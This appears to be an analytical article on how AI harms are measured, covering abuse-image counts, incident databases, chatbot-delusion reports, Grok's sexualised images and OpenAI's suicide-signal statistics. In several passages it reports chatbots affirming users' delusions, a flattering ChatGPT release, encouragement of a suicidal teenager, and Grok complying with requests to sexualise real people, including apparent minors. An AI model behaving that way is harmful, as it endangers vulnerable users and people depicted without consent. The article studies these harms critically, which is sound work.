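The trend is harder to read. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, 14% more than in 2024. But 3,443 of those were videos, up from 13 in 2024. These figures imply that the IWF found about 7,000 still images in 2024, and that the number fell by about a third in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025.

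Offenders may have moved from stills to video in 2025, but analysts may also have recognised fewer of the stills. They used to look for an overly polished finish, but by 2025 many AI images were grainy and badly lit like ordinary photographs. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that analysts often know an image is synthetic only because they recognise the victim. An AI image of a child they have never seen may therefore be counted in the other 99%. As image generators improve, the IWF will miss more of their output, so its count could fall while the real number rises.

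A few prolific offenders can also affect the count, since some generate large sets of images of the same child. For these reasons, the IWF's figures are weak evidence for a change of 14%, though they are good evidence that realistic AI abuse videos went from very rare to common in its caseload within a year.

### Incident lists

Several organisations keep public lists of incidents in which AI has done harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit news reports, and the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Researchers often calculate percentages from the entries, and these can look like prevalence figures.

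*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a funnel with four stages that a harm must pass through to appear on such a list. Somebody must recognise that AI was involved, somebody must report the harm, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. The chances of passing each stage multiply, so moderate differences at each stage produce much larger differences in the share of harms listed.

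The following numbers are invented, but they show the size of the effect:

| Chance of getting through | Fatal crash of a self-driving car | Teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Someone recognises AI's role | 90% | 10% |
| Someone reports it | 50% | 10% |
| The database picks it up | 20% | 5% |
| It fits the definition | 90% | 50% |
| **All four** | **8.1%** | **0.025%** |

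With these chances, dependence could be 100 times as common as fatal crashes and still appear on the list only a third as often.

The last filter is especially likely to exclude slow harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that both databases it used, including AIAAIC, define an incident as a single event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, makes the same point about dependency and gradual persuasion. It also notes that all the descriptions came from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from children. The lists sometimes record related events separately, so the same event may appear more than once.

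Media coverage has the largest influence on incident lists. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that newspapers prefer surprising or controversial cases, and that people submit only a very small fraction of reported cases to the AI Incident Database, almost all of them in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the lists over-represent large English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. That could be because OpenAI's products are more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists would rather write about ChatGPT than a smaller rival.

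The bias also changes over time, so the trend isn't reliable either. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI systems, describes two opposite effects: public attention brings in more entries, and journalists stop writing about a type of failure once it becomes routine. A doubling of entries may therefore mean twice as many harms or twice as many reporters covering AI, and a fall may mean only that readers have lost interest.

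The lists are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. One well-documented case proves that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal teenager, and twenty cases may have something in common that a company can fix. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* also calls the lists a starting point for estimating how often harms occur. That seems too hopeful unless a second source shows what share of cases the lists include.

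### Volunteered case reports

Some projects collect reports of harm directly from the public instead of through journalists. The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them, collected accounts through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 of these accounts, of which 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

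A pair of clinicians read each report and decided whether it described delusions, and a third settled disagreements. They found delusions in 102 reports, or 55%. In 50 of those, the chatbot had affirmed the person's beliefs. Of all the reports, 6% mentioned an earlier diagnosis of psychosis, and four described a death by suicide.

The 55% is a share of the people who chose to fill in a form about harm from chatbots, not of all chatbot users or of users with mental health problems. Morrin and colleagues say this and describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection", the usual role of voluntary reports in drug safety.

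Comparing the number of reports with the estimate from Astral Codex Ten's readers shows how little it limits the true rate. According to the study, 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them developed delusions connected with a chatbot each year, there would be 90,000 cases, and the 102 reports would be about 0.1% of a year's cases. At the stricter rate of one in 100,000, there would be 9,000 cases, and the reports would be about 1%. Either share is believable for an English-language website run by a small support group, so we can't use the reports to tell which estimate is closer.

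The patterns within the 185 reports are also uncertain. Before the third clinician stepped in, the other two agreed on whether delusions were present in only 71% of cases, which is moderately better than chance. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had said the AI was conscious or alive, and whether they had isolated themselves. These questions may have increased how often relatives reported belief in AI consciousness, which was the most common theme of the delusions, and isolation, which was a very common outcome. ChatGPT appears in 68% of the reports, but Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may simply reflect its market share.

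The reported harm was concentrated between April and September 2025. One possible reason is that OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT in April that it later admitted was too flattering. Another is that the form opened in August, when those months were fresh in people's minds. Only 86 reports had a usable date, which is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The study describes the cases well. Grandiose delusions were 1.7 times as common as persecutory ones, and the typical person had used a chatbot for a year (though only 64 reports included the duration). A company could use these findings to design better tests, since a five-message test won't detect a problem that takes months to develop.

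### Tests with chosen prompts

Testers can look for harms themselves instead of waiting for someone to report them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and ParentsTogether, an American parents' organisation, have both tested chatbots by posing as children. Such tests give a failure rate, which is either the share of the testers' prompts that got a harmful answer or the number of harmful messages in a given number of hours of conversation.

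The denominator of the failure rate is the set of prompts the testers chose. They choose prompts likely to cause trouble, which is sensible when testing safeguards. But to turn the failure rate into a prevalence figure, we would have to know how often real teenagers send such prompts.

Suppose that a chatbot gives harmful answers to half of the test prompts, and that one in every 10,000 messages from real teenagers resembles those prompts. One message in 20,000 would then get a harmful answer. Suppose also that each teenager sends ten messages a day, or 3,650 a year. If all teenagers were equally likely to send the risky messages, about 17% would get at least one harmful answer in a year. If a small group in distress sent nearly all of them, the test result would still be 50%, but the share of teenagers who got a harmful answer might be below 1%, with some of that group getting them every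 week.

Test results also depend on how many times testers try each prompt. A chatbot that fails on 5% of attempts will fail at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Testers who try each prompt 20 times could report 5% if they count answers, or 64% if they count prompts that failed at least once. Real users can be more persistent than any tester, so a low failure rate doesn't prove that a chatbot is safe. Companies also change their models often, so a result may describe a version that no one can use any more.

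Testers sometimes draw conclusions about users that a test can't support. In its risk assessment of xAI's chatbot Grok, Common Sense Media (2026) describes relationship levels and "streaks" that unlock special clothing for a character, "creating dependency and unhealthy attachment patterns". A tester can confirm that the streaks exist, but can't tell from a test whether they make real users dependent.

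### Random samples of what Grok produced

Grok also has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to edit photographs. At the end of December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. Because Grok posted the results publicly, researchers could collect the images it produced for real users. With a random sample and a count of all the images, they could estimate how many sexualized images Grok had produced, which test prompts cannot show.

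CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted in the 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, were sexualised, including 101 of people who were probably children. Scaling up to all 4.6 million gives 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 of people who were probably children.

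Sampling error is tiny for the larger number, about 30,000 images either way. The classifier matters more. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini sort the images, with an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The score limits how far off the total could be, though it doesn't show which way the errors went. If all the errors were false alarms, sensitivity would be 100% and precision about 90.5%, and the true total would be 2.7 million. If they were all misses, the true total would be 3.3 million. The likely error from the classifier is therefore up to ten times the sampling error, but "about three million" still holds after allowing for both errors. This assumes that CCDH measured the score on a similar mix of images.

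The estimate for children depends on far fewer images (101), so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH's staff also checked these images by hand. This was essential, because if the classifier had mistaken 1% of the sexualised adults for children, it would have added about 130 false cases. The check couldn't recover images the classifier had missed. Sampling error aside, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

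The definition deserves more attention than either error. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. It didn't look at the users' prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The three million therefore includes pictures of invented people and of users who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. It isn't an estimate of non-consensual images or of victims. Estimating the number of victims would require a survey or identifying the people shown.

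The New York Times made its own estimate in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). It used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. It analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January and concluded that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days gives 1.8 million.

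The 65% and 41% estimates are closer than they look. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined another 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January, for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. About 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. If women also made up 81% of the sexualised people in CCDH's sample, sexualised women would account for about 53% of all its images, 12 points above the newspaper's 41%. Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative, which probably explains much of the remaining gap. An estimate of 85%, which TechSpot reported in January, is much harder to reconcile with the others.

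Bouchaud's figures for minors also depend a lot on the wording. Two percent of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but that includes innocent pictures. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share was 0.5%. The gap doesn't mean that either figure is wrong, because the two samples cover partly different days and the researchers used different AI models to judge age.

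In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) used a narrower measure, counting a conversation only if the user had explicitly asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. After X restricted the feature in January, they collected two million public Grok conversations in February and March by checking Grok's replies at random times of day. In 50,041 of these, Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve.

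| Estimate | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised men, women or children | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised women | At least 41% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Intimate image of a real person on explicit request | 3% of image conversations |

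Some of the drop to 3% is probably real, because X had limited image creation to paying users and then banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing. But the last row also leaves out many images that the other rows would have counted. Nobody has applied one definition to both periods, so the size of the real drop is unknown.

The study provides unusual detail about its classifier. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person who reviewed all of them confirmed 1,526, so the model's precision was 58%. Without the review, the result would have been 5.3% instead of 3%. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the result to 2.9%.

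The model may have missed more cases than Fontana and colleagues think. They infer that it missed few from its recall of about 98% in a test on 200 conversations, but the model had flagged half of those conversations, compared with only one in 19 in the full set. A recall of 98% in such a test means roughly one missed case among the 100 unflagged conversations. If 1% of all 47,398 unflagged conversations were missed cases, that would add another 474 and raise the share from 3% to 4%. The true share could be higher still, because one case in 100 is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

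The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the users in the data who asked Grok for an image. The nine most active accounted for a fifth of the cases. The cases made up 3% of the conversations in which Grok made an image and 0.07% of all the Grok conversations the researchers collected.

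## How companies turn chat logs into percentages

Outside researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Conversations with ChatGPT or Claude are private, so most of what we know about how often people discuss suicide with them comes from the companies that store the logs. To turn logs into a percentage, a company has to choose which accounts and dates to include, draw a sample, define a category, run a classifier and check it against human judgement. It also has to decide whether to count messages, conversations or people.

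OpenAI published the best-known figures of this kind in its mental health post of October 2025. It reported explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users, possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07%, and potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Some users show more than one of these signs, so the share with at least one is between 0.15% and 0.37%.

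OpenAI warns that because such conversations are so rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the numbers significantly. It doesn't seem to have revised the percentages since. Its user base has grown from about 800 million people a week to more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Applying the 0.15% to both totals gives a rise from 1.2 million people to 1.5 million, but this reflects only the larger user base, and nobody outside the company knows whether the 0.15% still holds.

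### Which chats go in

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and university economists, covers only consumer accounts. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, the study also leaves out people under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted and banned accounts, and people who had opted out of having their chats used for training. People who confide in a chatbot may be more likely to opt out or delete their accounts, in which case the study understates the share of such conversations. But those who opt out could also be mostly professionals protecting trade secrets, in which case the study overstates it.

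OpenAI didn't state in its mental health post whether it made the same exclusions, which week it looked at or how many users it sampled. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 0.15% includes teenagers, the focus of much of the debate. OpenAI didn't release its first report on teenagers' use until October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

A filter can change a result more than any of these exclusions. In February 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an index of how people use AI at work. The Axios article *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that 37.2% of queries sent to Claude were in the "computer and mathematical" category. But Deep Ganguli, who led the research team, told Axios that Anthropic had kept only conversations about work, so the 37.2% is a share of those. If half of all conversations had not been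 about work, the category's share of all queries would have been about 19%. A later edition, Anthropic (2026), also classifies personal and educational use.

Filtering out a small share of conversations can remove every example of a rare harm. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) is an academic study of 249,834 Claude conversations, which Anthropic shared after removing those that broke its usage policies. The removed conversations were fewer than 5% of the total, but that could be up to about 13,000. A type of harm found in 0.15% of conversations would account for about 400, and the filter could have removed all of them. This hardly matters for studying how people collaborate with AI, but it makes the data unsuitable for measuring misuse.

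Sample size is rarely a problem. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes a Microsoft study of about 200,000 conversations, and *What Google's new AI study tells us about how we really use AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Google study of 15 million. For a topic that makes up 2% of conversations, a random sample of 200,000 has a margin of error of 0.06 percentage points. A sample of 15 million reduces this to less than 0.01, which makes no practical difference. Size matters more for rarer categories. If a sign occurs in 0.01% of messages, a million messages would contain only about 100 with that sign, give or take about 20.

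### What the classifier looks for

The phrase "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" describes text. A message in which someone says they have chosen a date clearly fits it. A suicide note that a novelist writes for a character doesn't, but a classifier that sees only a few lines may not distinguish the two. It also can't always distinguish a nurse or a worried parent asking about lethal doses from a person in danger.

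Fiction is common enough in chat logs that mistaking it for real distress could distort prevalence figures. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. More than a third involved fiction, such as role-play, fan fiction or erotica. WildChat's users aren't typical, and the share among ordinary users is probably much lower. But if even 1% of ordinary conversations were fiction and the classifier mistook one in 20 of those for real distress, it would wrongly flag 0.05% of all conversations.

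For its emotional attachment category, OpenAI looks for signs that a user is attached to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. These signs appear in a chat log only if the user mentions them. The count therefore misses someone who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it, and it might include someone who jokes that ChatGPT is their only friend.

OpenAI uses detailed written guides to define these categories, but the post only summarises them. OpenAI has been more open about how it classifies ordinary topics. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that the files behind its regular usage statistics include the classifier's full instructions. Anyone can run those instructions on other conversations to see how they are classified.

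### How many flagged users are real cases

OpenAI explains in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the unsafe conversations. That is sensible for a safety system, because a false positive may only lead to someone being shown a hotline number they don't need, while a missed conversation could lead to a death. But it is a drawback when estimating prevalence, because the false positives are included in the count.

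Suppose 0.1% of a million users are planning suicide, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%.

| | Real case | Not a case |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the user | 800 | 999 |
| Classifier does not flag the user | 200 | 998,001 |

The classifier flags 1,799 users, of whom 800, or about 44%, are real cases. A company that counted every flagged user as a case would report a rate of 0.18%, nearly twice the true rate, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand healthy users.

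OpenAI does not publish the sensitivity or specificity of its system. The next table shows what the 0.15% would mean at different levels of specificity, if it is a raw count and the sensitivity is 80%.

| Specificity | Flagged users who are real cases | True weekly share |
|---|---|---|
| 99.85% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.9% | 33% | 0.06% |
| 99.95% | 67% | 0.13% |
| 99.99% | 93% | 0.18% |

The true share nearly triples between the second row and the last, though the specificity changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI's warning about small differences in measurement is therefore justified. The true share could also be above 0.15%. It would be about 0.3% if the classifier caught only half of the real cases and made almost no false alarms.

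OpenAI calls its figures estimates, so its staff may already have corrected them. The usual way is to have people review a random sample of the flagged conversations, which gives the precision, and to estimate how many cases the classifier misses. Then

true share = flagged share × precision / sensitivity

In the example, that is 0.18% × 0.44 / 0.80, or 0.1%. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether it did this calculation. It does report that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable, so that range doesn't measure how well the system detects distress.

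Measuring a classifier's errors takes a lot of reading when the category is rare. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, a reviewer would have to read about 200,000 random messages to find 100 such messages. Specificity is also hard to measure precisely. A reviewer who checked 3,000 harmless messages and found no false alarms could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate was below about 0.1%. The table shows that this limit is too high. Lowering it to 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

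Privacy makes it harder to check a classifier's accuracy. Nobody at OpenAI read users' messages for *How People Use ChatGPT*. David Deming, one of the economists who wrote it, explains on the blog forklightning that the team instead checked its classifiers against human judgements of WildChat messages. This works fairly well for common topics such as cooking, which probably look much the same in both datasets. For a rare category, a classifier's precision on WildChat could be quite different from its precision on ChatGPT's own logs, because precision depends on the base rate and on how much fiction the logs contain.

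### Messages, conversations or people

OpenAI gives each of its three estimates in two units. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, according to Rijo, and received more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That is about 25 messages per user each week, which allows a rough estimate of the number of flagged messages per flagged user.

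| Category | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Flagged messages per flagged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 8 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 4 |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The 8 is probably too high, because the message figure in that row is based on the broader definition. The last two rows don't have this problem.

A company could report a smaller number by quoting the share of messages or a larger one by quoting the share of users, and both would be accurate. The share of users is more useful for estimating how many people may need help, and the share of messages for estimating how much of the system's work involves people in distress. Heavy users dominate the share of messages, whereas the share of users counts someone who sends 500 messages a week the same as someone who sends two.

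False alarms can also inflate the share of users much more than the share of messages. Suppose a classifier sorts messages one at a time and wrongly flags one in 20,000 harmless messages. Those errors add only 0.005 percentage points to the share of messages. But a user who sends 25 messages a week has 25 chances of a false alarm, so if the errors fall at random, they add about 0.12 points to the share of users, which would be most of the 0.15%. In practice, errors probably cluster in the accounts of people who write crime novels or study medicine, which makes the effect smaller. A company can also reduce it by counting only users with more than one flagged message.

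According to The Decoder, OpenAI's count of weekly users may be slightly too high because some people use several accounts or devices. If someone in distress uses a separate account for those conversations, they are counted once among the flagged users but twice in the total.

### From a week to a year

OpenAI's weekly figures would be higher if measured over a year. The increase could vary widely, depending on how often the same people reappear from week to week.

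If the same 0.15% of users have such conversations every week, the yearly figure is also 0.15%. If instead every user has a 0.15% chance each week, regardless of what happened before, the share who have at least one such conversation in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.0015)⁵² ≈ 7.5%

The weekly estimate is consistent with a yearly figure of either one user in 667 or one in 13. The true figure is presumably in between, because suicidal crises last longer than a week for some people and recur for others. If half of each week's flagged users were the same people all year and the other half were drawn at random each week, the yearly figure would be about 3.9%, or one in 26. All of these figures assume that the same people use ChatGPT throughout the year.

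False alarms build up over a year as well. Suppose two-thirds of the weekly 0.15% are real cases and always the same people, and the remaining third are false alarms that fall on different users at random. At the end of the year, the real cases would still be 0.1% of users, but another 2.6% would have been wrongly flagged at least once. A classifier precise enough for a weekly count could therefore be almost useless for a yearly one. OpenAI could settle whether the same people recur from week to week by counting the different accounts flagged over 52 weeks and having people review a sample of them.

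### A million people a week

Since 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million, many news reports said more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. One of them, *More than a million people every week show suicidal intent when chatting with ChatGPT*, called the finding one of OpenAI's most direct statements on how AI can "exacerbate mental health issues".

OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of distress doesn't support the claim that the chatbot caused it, because the distress may have begun long before they opened the chat. OpenAI notes in its post that such symptoms exist in every society, so some people in any large group of users will have them.

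In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of adults say they seriously thought about suicide in the past year, and between 1% and 2% say they made a plan. If 1.5% of adults make a plan in a year and the crisis lasts about four weeks on average, roughly 0.15% are in such a crisis at some point in any given week. So OpenAI's figure is about what one would expect if its users were like other people and all those in crisis told ChatGPT about it.

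The match is partly luck, because the four weeks are a guess and many people in crisis surely don't tell a chatbot. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and are younger on average than American adults. If only a third of those in crisis confided in ChatGPT, its users would need to be at three times the normal risk to produce the same 0.15%. Still, given the base rate, a million people a week isn't evidence that ChatGPT's users are unusually distressed, let alone that ChatGPT caused their distress.

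If the conversations made things worse for one in 100 of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week. If they also helped two in 100, the net effect would be positive. The logs contain no comparison group, so they can't be used to distinguish between these two cases.

Chat logs could also be used to count how many people in distress received a bad answer, which is closer to measuring harm than counting people in distress. OpenAI estimates that a model update reduced such answers by 65% in real conversations about self-harm and suicide, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. It also reports that the new model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations. The other 9% can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million users receive bad answers each week, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and says that their error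 rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* is about use in general, but people often cite it in arguments over emotional reliance. OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted individual messages by topic, with up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. Deming says they chose this method because a single message often makes no sense by itself, and because some people keep one long conversation that jumps between subjects.

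By mid-2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work. Practical guidance made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. "Relationships and Personal Reflection" made up 1.9%, which Deming contrasts with a Harvard Business Review article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. That article relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit. People are probably far more likely to post about getting comfort from a chatbot than about getting help with a spreadsheet, so the logs are much better evidence on this point.

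However, the 1.9% is a share of messages, and the share of users who sent them could be much higher or lower. At 25 messages per user each week, it comes to about one such message for every two users. If nobody sent more than one, 48% of users would have sent one, but if a small group sent dozens each, the share could be below 1%. A request for advice about a divorce could also be counted under "practical guidance", or a request to draft a letter to an estranged father under "writing", which would leave them out of the 1.9%.

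A category's share of messages can also fall while the number of messages in it rises. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of work messages grew 3.4-fold, but their share fell from about half to 27% because other messages grew eightfold. Similarly, the share of emotional conversations could fall just because people started using the chatbot to make pictures.

OpenAI now updates these figures in a series called Signals. The October 2026 edition classifies a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), it covers only plans that individuals manage, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use. It also excludes users who haven't given their age as 18 or over.

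| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These changes are large, and OpenAI used the same instructions throughout, so most of them are probably real. Small differences are less reliable. The 2025 paper put technical help at nearly 12% of messages a year earlier, while Signals puts it at 13.5% for about the same time. The classifier's instructions hadn't changed, but the sample may have, because messages drop out of it when users later delete their accounts or opt out of training.

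Two Anthropic studies relate more directly to the debate over harms. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were affective, meaning that people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that Claude might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations, and higher rates in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

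Claude's 2.9% is a share of conversations, while ChatGPT's 1.9% is a share of messages, and the categories differ, so the figures don't show that people use Claude for emotional purposes more than ChatGPT. Claude is also popular with programmers, whose conversations enlarge the denominator. If Anthropic gained enough programmers to double the number of conversations, the 2.9% would fall to about 1.5% even if people confided in Claude as often as before.

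The disempowerment figure measures exposure, not harm. A classifier can detect that Claude confirmed someone's belief in a conspiracy, but usually can't detect whether the person already believed it just as firmly or later acted on it. The share of users exposed could also be much higher than the one in 1,000 reported for conversations, for the same reason that OpenAI's percentages are higher for users than for messages.

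### What outsiders can check

The companies publish their results in aggregate. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) allows anyone to reuse the Signals data, but the files contain percentages and no conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a study of chat histories donated by users in four countries, objects that outside researchers can't re-analyse such summaries.

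Balayn and colleagues propose judging any report on AI use by its question, its method and its sample. Many of the company documents they reviewed give too little detail about their methods, and few report where or when people use AI. Two of OpenAI's publications differ when judged this way.

| What a reader needs to know | Mental health post, 2025 | Signals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Weekly users, exclusions not given | Adults on individual plans, exclusions listed |
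| Dates | "A given week" | Every month for 27 months |
| Sample size | Not given | One million messages a month |
| Definitions | Summary | Full instructions to the classifier |
| Accuracy | A warning, but no error rates | Instructions tested on WildChat for the 2025 paper |

The figures on suicide and psychosis therefore have the least documentation, although they need it most because errors matter much more for rare categories. OpenAI might reply that publishing its exact definitions would help people evade its safeguards. That could justify withholding the definitions, but it would hardly justify withholding the sample size or the error rates.

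Anthropic has begun to let outside researchers use its chat logs to answer their own questions. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe the company's tool, Clio, in *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*. It uses AI models to find patterns across millions of conversations so that no person needs to read them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot with outside groups, including METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers receive counts and descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic says it reviews the data and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. This protects privacy but may remove rare harms from the results. The researchers also can't read the conversations to check whether the tool classified them correctly.

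The AI Observatory, led by researchers at Stanford and MIT, doesn't rely on the companies for data. It combined seven existing datasets of conversations that users had agreed to share. Anka Reuel, one of its leaders, told Guo in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that there was "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. The project found that Anthropic's filter would drop 48% of the conversations in this combined set. This is presumably the filter for work, since about half of them had nothing to do with it. The finding is a good reason not to treat Anthropic's work index as a picture of all use, but it doesn't affect the studies of emotional use and disempowerment, which weren't limited to work.

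The Observatory's figures on sensitive content are harder to interpret. *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know What a New AI Study* (2026), a post on the personal blog Ready Thoughts, gives 16.7% against 2.4% for sexual content and 27.5% against 5.66% for harassment and hate. It says both that the researchers applied Anthropic's filter to their own data and that the lower numbers are Anthropic's published figures. Comparing the researchers' data before and after filtering would show what the filter removes, while comparing it with Anthropic's published figures would also reflect differences in users, dates and chatbots.

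The first reading is doubtful, at least if the percentages are shares of all conversations. If the filter dropped 48% of conversations and 5.66% of the rest involved harassment or hate, then about half of the dropped ones must have involved it for the overall share to be 27.5%. That is hard to believe of people's private chats with AI. The percentages may be shares of some smaller group, such as conversations that a moderation system had already flagged. Until it is clear what they are percentages of, they shouldn't be quoted as the share of chats that companies hide.

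The Observatory's data also have limits. The conversations date from 2023 to 2025 and involve 52 models, many now out of date. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) points out that public chat datasets differ in their recruitment methods, incentives and collection dates. *ShareChat* (2025) notes that many come from a single plain interface without the features that shape how people use the real products. People who know researchers will read their chats may also hold back.

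WildChat, one of the seven datasets, shows how much usage figures depend on who takes part. Gupta and colleagues found that a few heavy users produced much of its fiction. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Jin and Thilakarathna, 2026) looked only at WildChat's 37,845 Australian conversations and found that most were about work. In OpenAI's own logs, by contrast, about 30% of messages in 2025 were about work. Neither the fiction nor the Australian result can be generalized to all ChatGPT users.

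The Observatory is also too small to check OpenAI's mental health estimates. It has 24,521 conversations from 5,000 users, and OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would amount to seven or eight of those users.

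## Where surveys and independent logs agree and differ

Researchers who can't get a company's chat logs can collect records from people's own devices. Some track volunteers' phones or computers, and others ask users to donate their browsing or chat histories. The AI companies don't control which users or categories these records cover, and researchers can compare the records with survey answers.

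Researchers were comparing surveys with logs before chatbots existed. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled studies that had both logged people's use of digital media and asked them about it. Fewer than 10% of people's estimates of their screen time fell within 5% of the logged time, according to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*. That is a strict test, since someone who spends three hours a day on a phone would have to guess to within nine minutes. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* notes that about as many studies found under-reporting as over-reporting, so pollsters have no standard correction to apply.

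In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported using social media for an average of 146 minutes a day, while their phones logged 102. Women overestimated by 53% and men by 25%. As a result, a logged difference of 23 minutes between women and men became a reported difference of 59 minutes. In *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, by contrast, phones logged 1.64 hours for the average adolescent, and the 495 participants reported 1.63 when asked after the tracking. An average can be right even if most individual answers are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out.

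### Browsing histories

Researchers have now made the same kind of comparison for AI. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and three colleagues collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 university students and 455 members of the public. On average, AI sites made up 1% of the students' website visits and 0.44% of the public's. A few people made most of the visits to AI sites.

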